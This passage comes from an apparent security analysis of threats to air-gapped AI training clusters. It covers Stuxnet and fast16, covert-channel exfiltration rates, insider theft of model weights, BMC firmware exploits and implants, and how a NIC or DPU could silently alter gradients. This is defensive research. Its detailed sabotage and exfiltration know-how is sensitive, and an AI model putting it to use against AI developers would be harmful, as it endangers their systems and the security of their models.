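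Agreement between two machines is therefore good evidence only if an attacker is unlikely to have altered both in the same way. AI clusters are vulnerable to this because they contain thousands of identical devices, often from the same supplier and running the same firmware. If all the network cards carried the same implant, repeating a training step on a second set of servers might reproduce the error. Recomputing the step on different hardware would be a stronger check.

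If an attacker puts a hardware implant in only one card in a thousand, a repeated calculation will probably run on clean cards and give a different answer. Altering every card avoids this but makes discovery more likely. An extra chip cannot copy itself from one machine to the others as fast16 could, but a firmware implant might if it could reach other devices through the cluster's management network.

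fast16 was also careful about where it spread. It refused to install itself on computers with any of 18 security products, and it was built to stay inside the local network. Stuxnet's 2009 version was much less restrained and reached about 100,000 computers around the world, where an antivirus company came across it in 2010. The difference probably helps explain why fast16 went unexplained for two decades.

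### Targets and attribution

SentinelLABS and Symantec gave different lists of targets. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of old software for the patterns in the patching rules and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of them. It listed the three engineering programs with the strongest matches as candidates: LS-DYNA, used for crash simulations among other things; PKPM, used for structural engineering; and MOHID, which models water systems. Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program, but did not confirm PKPM or MOHID. Its list is better supported because Symantec also examined what the added code checks for once inside a program, and those checks fit explosive simulations in LS-DYNA and AUTODYN.

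Albright is confident that the simulations were Iranian. Academic publications show that people in Iran used both programs at the time, and the focus on uranium also fits Iran. He concedes that he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. US intelligence also assessed in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, though Albright believes that computer simulations continued on a small scale.

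The best evidence for an American author is the leaked NSA tool, which helped the agency's hackers recognise other malware on a computer they had broken into. Its entries usually indicated whether the malware was friendly or a reason to withdraw, but the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges it "probably US in origin". Its similarity to Stuxnet also suggests an American author, as both quietly falsified data, probably to slow the same nuclear program. Zetter's *Zero Day* adds that the two operations overlapped, since the attackers registered internet addresses for Stuxnet in November 2005.

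That evidence is suggestive but isn't proof. The entry shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and wanted its staff to leave it alone, which would make just as much sense if Israel or another ally had written it. The researchers found no code shared with Stuxnet. Symantec names no country, and the NSA and CIA neither confirmed nor denied involvement when Planet Money asked. A US or allied origin seems likely, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

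### How far the comparison with AI training goes

Stuxnet and fast16 support the second premise fairly well. Both carried out their sabotage without live instructions, and neither needed to send data out of the site. They also suggest that states sometimes prefer slow, deniable damage to destruction.

But both depended on detailed knowledge of the target. Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a working copy of a Natanz cascade, with real uranium gas. Even so, Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, which would have made the earlier, valve-closing version useless. The makers of fast16 had to keep up with changes in their victims' software. Symantec found that the 101 rules fall into groups tailored to up to ten builds of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. One group for an older build seems to have been added after a group for a newer one, perhaps because the victims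 had gone back to the older build when their results looked wrong.

Vikram Thakur of Symantec suggested to Zetter Zero Day that the attackers might have been receiving intelligence each time the engineers switched builds. This is an inference from the order of the rules. If it is correct, fast16 itself needed no exit path, but its operators still needed a spy or other malware to tell them what software the engineers were using. An air gap would then hinder sabotage more than the malware's design alone suggests. It would still hinder sabotage less than theft, because an insider can remember the name of a software version.

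The attackers also had ways to deliver revised code. In Symantec's records, a Stuxnet version first infected a target an average of 19 days after it was built. An implant in a server would be much slower to revise, since the attacker would have to wait for the victim to install a firmware update or a spare part.

In other respects, an attack on an AI cluster may be easier to prepare than the one on Natanz was. A state with its own AI industry can buy or rent similar accelerators and network cards to test on, and many companies use the same drivers and software libraries. The state would still lack the victim's model and private code. fast16's makers could also rely on uranium behaving the same way whichever program simulates it, whereas nobody can know years in advance which numbers will matter in a model that its developers have not yet designed.

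Neither case shows that anyone can hide such an attack in hardware. fast16 was a Windows driver that would not run on Windows 7 or later. Stuxnet's last stage sat inside industrial controllers, hidden from their owners, but it was an altered control program that engineers could have removed by reloading clean code. Iran's nuclear program, which Stuxnet targeted, may also have suffered hardware sabotage. Albright and colleagues cite a New York Times report that a foreign intelligence service sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges, causing limited damage. These units were not quite implants, because making them fail gave nobody control over them, but they entered a closed site as ordinary equipment and needed no network connection to do harm.

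## Measurements of what can leave or enter an air-gapped cluster

Stuxnet and fast16 could do damage without sending anything out, but a thief has to get stolen data past the air gap, either with an insider's help or through a covert channel. Researchers have measured covert channels for more than 25 years, so we can estimate how long a theft through one would take.

### Laboratory rates and distances

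Computers give off radio waves, sound, light and heat as they work. In a typical experiment, researchers equip an isolated computer with software that varies one of these emissions to represent ones and zeros, and try to read the signal with a nearby receiver. Because the researchers install the software themselves, the results show how fast data could leave but not how hard it is to get the software in.

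Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has run many of these experiments. In *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), he tested sending data by radio waves from the memory of three desktop computers. He received 1,000 bits per second at 3 meters, with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong. At 100 bits per second, he received every bit correctly at 7 meters. Above 5,000 bits per second, the error rate was mostly over 5%.

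Errors slow a channel but don't stop it, because the sender can add redundancy. If a fraction p of the bits arrive wrong at random, each bit sent can carry at most 1 − H(p) bits of usable data, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At a 4% error rate, this limit is about 0.76, so Guri's fastest reliable channel could carry roughly 760 usable bits per second.

Most other channels are slower. *xLED* (2017), from Guri's group, lists rates that researchers had published by then. *MAGNETO* (2018) measured magnetic fields from a processor. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) signalled by controlling the power of USB devices, including a charging phone. The figure for heat comes from a comparison in *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025).

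| Medium | What produced the signal | Published rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | USB connection | 4,800 bits per second | *xLED* |
| Radio | Memory | 1,000 bits per second at 3 m, 100 at 7 m | Guri |
| Light | Keyboard lights | 150 bits per second | *xLED* |
| Sound | Loudspeakers | Under 100 bits per second | *xLED* |
| Sound | Hard disk | 3 bits per second | *xLED* |
| Sound | Cooling fans | 0.25 bits per second | *xLED* |
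| Magnetic field | Processor | 5 bits per second within 3 cm | *MAGNETO* |
| USB power | Charging phone | 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second | Choi and colleagues |
| Heat | Neighbouring computer | 0.002 bits per second at 40 cm | Staat and colleagues |

Data could also leave through power lines, which matter for a data center because the cables run outside the room. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of the field, cites a 2019 experiment called PowerHammer that sent data out of a computer this way, but the survey doesn't give a data rate.

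The receiver may be a device that staff already carry. *COVID-bit* (2022) used an ordinary smartphone to pick up emissions from a computer's power supply, and its title includes the advice to keep at least 2 meters away. *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch to pick up ultrasound.

All these channels use ordinary computers controlled by malicious software. A hardware implant could contain a circuit designed to leak data. *Analog Pin Directionality as an Exfiltration Attack Surface in Mixed-Signal ICs* (2026) tested such a circuit in a real chip and recovered a 256-bit message at 6 bits per second without errors. The paper estimates from measurements of signal quality that the circuit could support up to 10,000 bits per second. An implant could also include a radio, as the NSA's implant for HP servers did. Ordinary radios can send millions of bits per second, so altered hardware could exceed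 the rates in the table.

### How a data center differs from the laboratory

There seems to be no published test of any of these channels in a working data center. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) lists a lack of interference as one of the preconditions for such an attack. A data center would rarely meet this precondition, because thousands of similar servers give off radio waves at similar frequencies, their fans would drown out most sounds, and the cooling system removes the heat that a thermal channel would need.

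Training also keeps the machines busy, and Guri warned that a heavy workload elsewhere on the transmitting computer might interrupt his radio signal. He found that the channel still worked from inside a virtual machine, with under 1% of the bits wrong.

Shielding and distance are probably larger obstacles than noise. In Guri's tests, copper foil effectively blocked the radio signal. Even without shielding, a signal with a range of 7 meters would often not reach the outside of a large building, so someone would have to bring a receiver inside. Cameras can read flickering status lights from much farther away, up to hundreds of meters according to Guri's survey, but only with a line of sight to the lights.

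Some channels would still work through shielding, because magnetic fields can pass through the metal cages that block radio waves. The signal fades quickly with distance, and *MAGNETO* reported only 0.2 bits per second at 12.5 centimeters, with 10% of the bits wrong. An implant could wait for a quiet period, such as a pause for repairs, or repeat a short message for months.

The laboratory rates are therefore probably higher than malicious software could achieve on standard servers. For an implant with its own transmitter, the main limits would be shielding and the risk of someone detecting its signal.

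### What a thief could steal through a slow channel

A model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, half the size assumed earlier, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Stealing it at 1,000 bits per second would take 8 billion seconds, or about 254 years. At a million bits per second, far faster than any channel in the table above, it would still take about 93 days.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
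|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.26 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Short text document | 40,000 | 11 hours | 40 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 megabytes of source code | 80 million | 2.5 years | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| One trillion weights | 8 trillion | 254,000 years | 254 years | 93 days |

Compressing the weights from 8 bits each to 4 would only halve the transmission time. Using many transmitters would help more in theory. A thousand channels, each carrying 1,000 bits per second, could together send the weights in 93 days. But transmitters in the same room would interfere with one another, and the attacker would have to keep a receiver close to all of them for three months without anyone noticing.

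A slow channel therefore mainly endangers small secrets, such as passwords, encryption keys and short descriptions of how the company trains its models. Some of these protect much larger secrets. For example, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would limit the outgoing bandwidth of the systems that hold the weights and require encrypted drives for larger transfers. An attacker who copied a drive containing the weights in transit would need only its key to read them.

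Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, also conclude that very slow channels can't carry bulk data but could signal the results of a hidden computation. They studied how inspectors might check a data center whose owner is trying to hide something. They estimate that the owner of a 200,000-GPU cluster could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures, nearly enough for four 256-bit keys.

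The worst case is much faster because the owner hides data in the model's own answers. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and each token carries about 0.1 bits of hidden data, even with inspectors checking the answers. Across the cluster, that adds up to 40 million bits per second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. The estimate assumes that the owner controls every answer and that the cluster is running at full capacity. It does not apply to an air-gapped training cluster, which sends no answers to outside users, but it shows how much protection can be lost when a company uses the model to serve customers.

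### Malware that has crossed air gaps

All 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) publicly known to target air-gapped networks used USB drives to carry data across the gap, according to a comparison by the security company ESET (2021). ESET also concluded that all 17 were built for some form of espionage. It had heard claims that attackers had used sound, radio or similar channels, but it found no publicly documented case.

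Most of the frameworks needed no accomplice on site. They infected an internet-connected computer and waited for someone to plug in a USB drive. When that person later used the drive on the isolated network, the malware collected files and hid them on the drive. It sent them to the attacker once the drive was back in a connected computer. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, and ESET concluded that someone on site must have handled the drives.

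This evidence has gaps. Security software on an isolated network cannot report what it finds to its maker, so companies like ESET probably miss many attacks. Attacks that use infected drives are also easier to discover than those that use radio signals, which leave nothing for investigators to find. All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, but AI clusters mostly run Linux. Attackers still have good reason to prefer drives, which carry far more data than any covert channel in the table and work at any distance.

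Later cases fit the pattern. According to Guri, the security company Kaspersky found malware in August 2023 that used infected USB drives to attack isolated networks, and attributed it to a group called APT31. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that another espionage group, GoldenJackal, had targeted air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019. The group also attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. The embassy attack began more than two years before ESET's survey appeared, so more than 17 frameworks already existed when the survey was published.

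There seems to be no confirmed new case from 2025 or 2026. The nearest candidate is GoSerpent, malware that went unnoticed for about five years, according to *Dangerous new GoSerpent malware is apparently on the hunt for government secrets* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Its use against air-gapped systems is unconfirmed.

### What an insider adds

An insider can carry much more data than a covert channel can. If an employee takes a whole day to fill a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive with weights and carry it out of the building, the average rate is about 93 million bits per second, more than 90,000 times that of Guri's memory channel at 3 meters.

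Insiders have taken large amounts of data out of secure organisations. Guri cites Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst who leaked hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, and Snowden, who reportedly downloaded documents onto portable storage devices. The US Department of Defense had already banned flash drives from government computers after the Agent.btz malware infected a classified network in 2008, so the later leaks suggest that banning drives is not enough.

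Insiders also have physical access and knowledge. They can bring a receiver within range of a weak signal, or collect a drive that an implant has filled. They can find out which of many stored models is worth stealing and who holds the keys. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a RAND list of ways to attack AI companies that includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

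An insider who can already copy the weights doesn't need an implant. Combining an implant with an insider is more useful when the insider can touch the machines but cannot log in, as with a technician who replaces failed parts. The implant could gather the data and the technician could carry it out, perhaps unknowingly, much as contractors probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Searches at the door and a rule that nobody works alone would make this harder, but the air gap does little to prevent it. For stealing a whole model, an insider is a much more serious exception to the argument than a covert channel.

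### Orders in and reports out

An air gap also cuts the attacker off from the implant. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* notes that attackers who get malware across an air gap can run only attacks they planned in advance, and get no immediate feedback on whether those attacks worked. ESET found that about half of the 17 frameworks could only send data out, so their operators could not update them or send them new commands. An implant like this has to act on a timer or respond to conditions it can detect locally, as fast16 did when it waited for a simulated explosion.

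According to Staat and colleagues, a way into the cluster would let the attacker change the malware as defences change, choose a new target, time the damage to match outside events, and remove an implant before investigators find it. The original route may not be available again, especially if the attacker altered a single shipment.

Staat and colleagues showed that a device without a radio can receive radio signals. In all 14 devices they tested, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, the wiring picked up signals that the device's own software could detect. A small development board received 1,000 bits per second from a 20-watt transmitter 20 meters away, with 6.2% of the bits wrong. It also received data from 5 meters away through a concrete wall. Earlier methods of sending data into air-gapped systems generally needed a sensor such as a microphone or camera, and most needed a clear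 line of sight.

It is unclear whether this would work on a server. Staat and colleagues tested boards without their cases, and a metal enclosure removed the effect. A server's metal case and a shielded rack would both weaken the signal. The software also needs access to a component that measures voltages, which some controllers on server boards have.

The updates and data that the cluster routinely receives may offer an easier way in. An attacker who controls a supplier could put new instructions for an implant in a firmware update. Training data arrives in far larger amounts, and an implant that handles it might recognise a message there. The attacker would first have to get the message into data that the company chose to use. The message would then have to survive filtering and conversion into numbers, and reach the altered device unencrypted. Staff can also carry instructions in, knowingly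 or not.

An implant needs only one bit to report that it is working, and even the heat channel in the table could send a bit in about eight minutes. Slow covert channels may therefore be more useful for sabotage than for stealing weights.

An attacker with no channel to the implant can still watch what the company does. A delayed release or a disappointing model would be weak evidence that sabotage had worked. An attacker who had tried to subvert the model could test it directly once the company released it, but by then it would be too late to change what the implant had done to that model.

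## Security audits of server management controllers

An implant that gets no outside instructions can use only what it can reach from its position. Few devices in a server can reach as much as the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to manage the machine remotely, so it is the most discussed place for an implant. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in BMC firmware, and attackers have installed malicious BMC firmware on working servers.

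### How a BMC works

A BMC is a small computer on the server's motherboard, with its own processor, memory, storage chip and network connection, and often its own copy of Linux. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, notes in the slides for his talk *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) that only cutting the mains power stops it.

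An administrator who logs in to a BMC can usually:

- turn the server on and off
- see its screen and type as if sitting at its keyboard
- start it from a disk image that the BMC supplies
- replace the motherboard's firmware, and the BMC's own
- read its temperatures, fan speeds and power use

An attacker who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can use any of its functions. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't remove the attacker, because the BMC's firmware is on a separate chip. An altered BMC could also report normal temperatures during an attack, much as Stuxnet showed operators normal centrifuge speeds.

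Like other servers, AI machines have baseboard management controllers (BMCs). NVIDIA's DGX H100 uses one, and the company's GB200 manual describes another in the switch trays.

A BMC does not perform training computations, so an implant there would need a further step to change a gradient. It could restart the server with altered software or firmware, or it might access the server's memory directly. Moore reports that on one older HPE model, the BMC can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it. He found this harder on newer boards, and some server settings block it. Stopping a training run is much easier, because turning servers off is a normal BMC function.

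### The management network

Operators connect a cluster's baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to a management network so they can manage thousands of servers at once. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that in GPU clusters this network could give an attacker a route from one compromised BMC to other machines.

*A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes how an attacker could spread from one BMC across a whole management segment and force thousands of servers to restart continuously. Operators would have to go to the machines to stop it. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only functions that BMCs already have.

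Operators usually keep the management network separate from the one that carries training traffic. This keeps outsiders away from the BMCs, which can still reach one another. Moore recommends putting each BMC on its own virtual network where possible. He also warns that some boards send BMC traffic through the server's ordinary network port, where it may bypass the separation the operators planned.

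Attackers can also reach a BMC from inside the server. On many boards, anyone with full control of the server's operating system can add a BMC account without knowing a BMC password. An attack could also start from a component, and Moore gives a counterfeit part as one example. The BMC requests device information from power supplies, NICs and GPUs over an internal connection that does not authenticate the device that replies, and Moore found errors in how BMCs process the replies. In an air-gapped cluster, a counterfeit spare NIC could therefore give an attacker access to the BMC and, through it, to the rest of the cluster.

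### What auditors examine

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. An attacker might use an exploit to install an implant, but a corrupt factory employee who loads the firmware can install one without an exploit.

Auditors mostly study the firmware that a manufacturer distributes to all its customers. They can find vulnerabilities in it and prove them by writing exploits, but they would not find an implant installed on one customer's servers, because it would not be in the copy they studied. They would also struggle to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake.

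### NVIDIA's audit of AMI firmware

NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team audited BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. The team presented the work in a talk called *Breaking BMC* at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 (DEF CON, 2023). According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits without source code for the firmware.

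One exploit took control of the BMC during login, before it checked a password. The firmware lacked several standard protections that make such bugs harder to exploit, and the team said the work was not difficult.

The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard to change how the server started, and gained access to the operating system without a password. Secure Boot, a check that lets only approved software start, was off on that machine, but the team also showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing to the chip that holds the motherboard's firmware settings. This is the best evidence here that an implant in a BMC could reach the software that runs training, although the team did not alter any computation.

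AMI fixed the flaws after NVIDIA reported them. AI companies have also started looking for such flaws. Supermicro credits security testers at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, with finding another flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware.

### Binarly and the repeated Supermicro fixes

A BMC should install new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. The security company Binarly found that this check was unreliable on Supermicro boards. The firmware file contains a list of the sections that the signature covers, and the BMC used that list before verifying that the file was genuine. An attacker could change the list so that the BMC checked genuine code but installed altered code.

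NVIDIA's team found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), published that September, reported that Binarly could bypass the fix and had found a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. Supermicro fixed both, and Binarly bypassed both fixes. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) concluded that the fixes released in January 2026 worked. Repairing the original flaw took more than a year and three rounds of updates.

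One of the boards had a root of trust, a component that all other checks on the machine rely on. It was meant to stop altered firmware from running, but Ivanov found that it checked only the first stage of the BMC's start-up, and Binarly's altered code ran in the next stage. A buyer who saw a root of trust on the specification sheet would have thought the BMC much better protected than it was.

To use these flaws, an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the altered file. Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, described the second route to Goodin (2025) in *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. If attackers broke into the servers that distribute updates, customers would download altered firmware from the official source and the BMC would accept it. An air gap would not stop this, because operators would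 carry the file across it themselves.

Binarly wrote working exploits and confirmed on a real board that its altered code ran. There is no public sign that attackers have done the same. The official record for one of the flaws, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), lists exploitation as "none".

### The AMI flaw that attackers used

Eclypsium disclosed another flaw in AMI's firmware in March 2025. It let an attacker skip the login and gain full administrator access by making a request appear to come from the server itself. On June 25, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. According to Eclypsium, this was the first BMC flaw on the list.

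CISA's listing is stronger evidence of a real threat than an audit, because CISA requires evidence of actual attacks. But its notice doesn't describe the attackers, the victims or what happened to the servers, and it is unknown whether the attackers installed an implant.

### runZero's findings and scans

Moore's research, presented in August 2026, was much broader, covering 282 firmware versions he had collected from 40 vendors. He used AI models to help search them, processing 38 billion tokens in a month. He confirmed 123 findings, rated nine of them critical and 14 high, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. He tested some of the findings on nine physical servers and others on emulated machines.

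Attackers need a login to exploit most of the flaws. The exceptions are four chains of flaws, in firmware from three sources, that give an attacker administrator access without a password. Even with that access, permanently altering the firmware is tough, according to Moore, and reaching the server is tougher. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI products among those affected, along with OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA and others build on. runZero is withholding the technical details of individual flaws until vendors have had time to respond, so outsiders can't yet check most of them.

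Moore also scanned about 125,000 management devices on the public internet and 130,000 inside corporate networks. Nearly all the corporate devices were BMCs. The table shows what share of the devices an attacker could exploit without a password. Roughly 28,000 of the internet devices were probably decoys set up to attract attackers, so the middle column gives the rates without them.

| Flaws counted | Internet | Internet without decoys | Corporate networks |
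|---|---|---|---|
| Those already known | 2.0% | About 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Those plus Moore's new findings | 22.9% | About 29% | 29.2% |

Without the decoys, the two groups are about equally exposed to the full set of flaws. Flaws that were already public are still more than three times as common inside corporate networks. One explanation is that owners patch more slowly when they think a firewall protects them. Another is what Moore calls survivor bias, since the easiest targets may not last long on the internet. (TechSpot's article on the research says that 54% of about 86,000 BMCs on the internet had a critical flaw, a higher figure than the slides support.)

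These rates don't carry over directly to an AI cluster. Corporate networks contain many old servers, which are much more likely to have some weaknesses. Moore found the factory password in use on 8.6% of the HPE iLO 4 controllers whose password data he captured, but on only one of 4,185 from the next generation. A cluster also tends to have thousands of identical servers. If their firmware has a flaw, nearly all of them have it, so the share of vulnerable BMCs will probably be close to either zero or 100%.

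### iLOBleed

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's BMC, iLO. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says that Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in the iLO firmware of Iranian organisations. The attackers set the implant to erase the server's disks at intervals, even after an administrator reinstalled the operating system.

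iLOBleed also protected itself from updates. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, the implant blocked the update, displayed a fake progress screen and then reported the new version number. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, an infected controller still had a visible fault. HPE had redesigned the login page in later versions, but the implant showed the new version number on the old page.

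Amnpardaz and HPE disagreed about how well patches protected customers. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a discussion on HPE's support forum, a customer posted HPE's reply that the implant exploited a flaw HPE had patched in 2017. An Amnpardaz employee answered that attackers could reinstall an older, vulnerable firmware version, infect the server, and then appear to upgrade it again. HPE's next generation of controllers could block such downgrades, but only if customers turned the protection on.

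The evidence for iLOBleed comes mainly from one company, and SecurityWeek noted that the company gave no other information about the victims. HPE accepted that the implant existed and identified the flaw, which makes the report more credible. Nobody has established how the attackers got in. They may well have broken into the network first, so iLOBleed isn't evidence that anyone altered a server before delivery.

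iLOBleed makes it more plausible that an implant can work without further instructions. Unlike Stuxnet and fast16, it was in firmware, and it could repeat its sabotage on a timer. An air gap would not have stopped it once it was installed. However, the sabotage was crude, and victims noticed it at once. No similar implant is publicly known to have degraded a calculation from a baseboard management controller (BMC).

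### BMCs behind an air gap

An air gap prevents attackers on the internet from sending anything to BMCs. To use the AMI flaw or one of Moore's chains, an attacker would need somebody or something already inside the cluster.

An altered BMC doesn't need a vulnerability to control its own server, but it could use one to spread to others. Suppose a factory altered one board in every thousand, so that a cluster of 5,000 servers contains about five altered BMCs. If the other BMCs have a flaw that can be exploited without a password, and all are on one management network, those five might take over the rest. An attacker who could rely on this could alter far fewer boards, with less risk of discovery before delivery. If the operators had put each BMC on its own virtual network, the implant would probably remain on five servers. Spreading also creates traffic on the management network, which should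 be quieter and easier to monitor than the training network.

An attacker can alter a BMC after the server has left the factory. Eclypsium demonstrated in 2019 that an attacker could rent a whole server from a cloud company and change its BMC firmware, and that the change would remain when the next customer rented the server. An AI company that builds an isolated cluster from rented servers could therefore include an implant left by an earlier customer.

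Patching is harder in an air-gapped cluster. An operator who installed Supermicro's January 2025 fix and then disconnected the cluster would have been left with a signature check that Binarly soon learned to bypass. Each later fix would have had to pass the site's review of incoming files. US agencies had three weeks to deal with the AMI flaw, a deadline that would be hard to meet for a site that must test every update and carry it in by hand.

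Patches also protect only BMCs that are still clean. iLOBleed showed that an altered BMC can fake its own update, so operators can't rely on the version number it reports. They would need to read the firmware chip with separate equipment or use attestation, in which a device signs a statement of what it is running. A component that the implant cannot control would have to do the signing.

Slow patching helps attackers who alter spare parts more than those whose implants are already in place. Moore's month of AI-assisted work raised the share of corporate devices known to be exploitable without a password from 8.3% to 29.2%, and future searches will probably find more flaws in firmware that isolated clusters already run. An implant that shipped before a flaw was discovered can't exploit it without receiving new instructions, but an attacker who alters a spare part after the discovery can include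 an exploit for it. The longer a cluster goes without updates, the more flaws that attacker can choose from.

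## Security audits of network cards, data processing units and GPU firmware

GPUs, network cards (NICs) and data processing units (DPUs) handle gradients, which a BMC does not, so an implant in one of them could tamper with training directly. Researchers have published much less about the firmware of these devices than about BMCs or UEFI, the motherboard's firmware. UEFI doesn't handle gradients, but it runs before the operating system and can change it.

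### How a device reads and writes memory

Most fast devices use direct memory access (DMA), which spares the processor from copying every byte:

1. The operating system sets aside a region of memory and gives the device its address.
2. The device reads or writes that region by itself while the processor does other work.
3. The device signals that it has finished.

Without further protection, a device can ignore the memory address it was given and access any other. A network card with altered firmware could read passwords from memory or overwrite part of the operating system. Servers limit this with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a component between the devices and main memory. The operating system tells the IOMMU which memory pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any other page.

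In *Can you still trust your network card?* (2010), Duflot, Perez, Valadon and colleagues took over a Broadcom network card through a flaw in its remote-management firmware, then used DMA to take control of the host's Linux system.

*Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell, Gutstein and colleagues, 2019) tested how well the IOMMU protects against a malicious device. The researchers built a device that imitated an ordinary NIC closely enough for operating systems to accept it. Many systems left the IOMMU off by default. Even with it on, the device could run programs with full privileges on macOS and FreeBSD, partly because those systems kept sensitive data in the same pages as network traffic. On Linux, the device could bypass the IOMMU entirely.

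Linux developers later added protections, but mainly for external devices, such as those plugged into a laptop's Thunderbolt port. Linux generally still trusts a card inside a server. Both studies used ordinary computers, so they show that a malicious NIC can take over its host, but they don't show that this has happened in an AI cluster.

### Why network cards can reach GPU memory

AI clusters extend DMA across the network with remote direct memory access (RDMA). *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) explains that RDMA lets servers exchange data without involving their processors. NVIDIA's version for GPUs lets a NIC read and write GPU memory directly, so gradients don't have to pass through the server's main memory.

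Outgoing gradients bypass main memory because it is too slow to relay them. A NIC that carries 400 gigabits per second moves 50 gigabytes per second, so a server with eight of them, one for each GPU, can send 400 gigabytes per second. Relaying that data through main memory would require writing it and reading it back, which would use 800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth before counting incoming data. A typical two-processor server built for NVIDIA's H100 GPUs has about 600.

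Direct access also makes the IOMMU less useful, because data can travel between a NIC and a GPU through a switch inside the server without passing through the IOMMU. Operators can force the data through the IOMMU, but NVIDIA warns in the documentation for NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, that this can slow transfers badly or make them hang. Operators who keep the direct route for this reason depend on the GPU's own settings to limit which parts of its memory a NIC can use. There seems to be no published test of those settings against an altered NIC.

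Even a perfect IOMMU would leave the gradients exposed, because the NIC needs access to them to send them. An altered NIC could change a gradient and calculate a correct checksum for the changed data, so the receiving NIC would accept it. When a company splits a large model across servers, NICs may carry weights too.

Whether operators can detect a change to the gradients depends partly on where an altered NIC makes it. Many clusters combine gradients in a ring, where each server adds its own gradient to a partial sum and passes the result on. Once the sum is complete, the servers pass it around the ring again. If the NIC changes a partial sum, every copy of the model receives the same wrong total, so comparing the copies would not reveal the error. Comparing them would reveal a change to the completed sum, because only the servers further along the ring receive it.

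### Data processing units

A DPU is a network card with a computer on it. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 combines a ConnectX-7, the company's standard NIC, with 8 to 16 processor cores, separate memory and its own copy of Linux. *Disaggregated Memory with SmartNIC Offloading* (2024) treats the DPU and its host as two separate machines on the network, either of which can start an RDMA transfer. An implant in a DPU would have the same access to gradients as one in a NIC, with far more computing power to analyse them.

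Operators often use DPUs to enforce security rules. A firewall on the DPU can keep working after an attacker takes over the server's operating system, while one on the server fails. *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (2023) describes a mode in which the DPU's processors manage all of the card's resources, and a restricted version that further limits the server's access. These modes protect the DPU from a compromised server, but they also make it harder for software on the server to inspect the DPU, which would help an implant on the DPU avoid detection.

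DPUs can also encrypt stored data. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021) lists hardware on the card for encrypting network traffic and disks. A DPU that encrypts checkpoints handles them unencrypted and may hold the keys. An implant in the DPU could therefore collect secrets, such as the keys, that are small enough to send out through a slow covert channel.

*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) found that the functions running on these cards are poorly isolated, so one compromised function endangers the rest. It cites attacks on popular cards that corrupted network packets, stole the rules for inspecting traffic and blocked the connection between the card and its host. Packet corruption is the closest of these to gradient corruption, though none of those experiments targeted a training run.

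NVIDIA signs the firmware of its recent NICs and DPUs, and the cards are supposed to reject anything else. The operator can replace the Linux system on a DPU, but not the firmware beneath it.

### NVIDIA's networking bulletins

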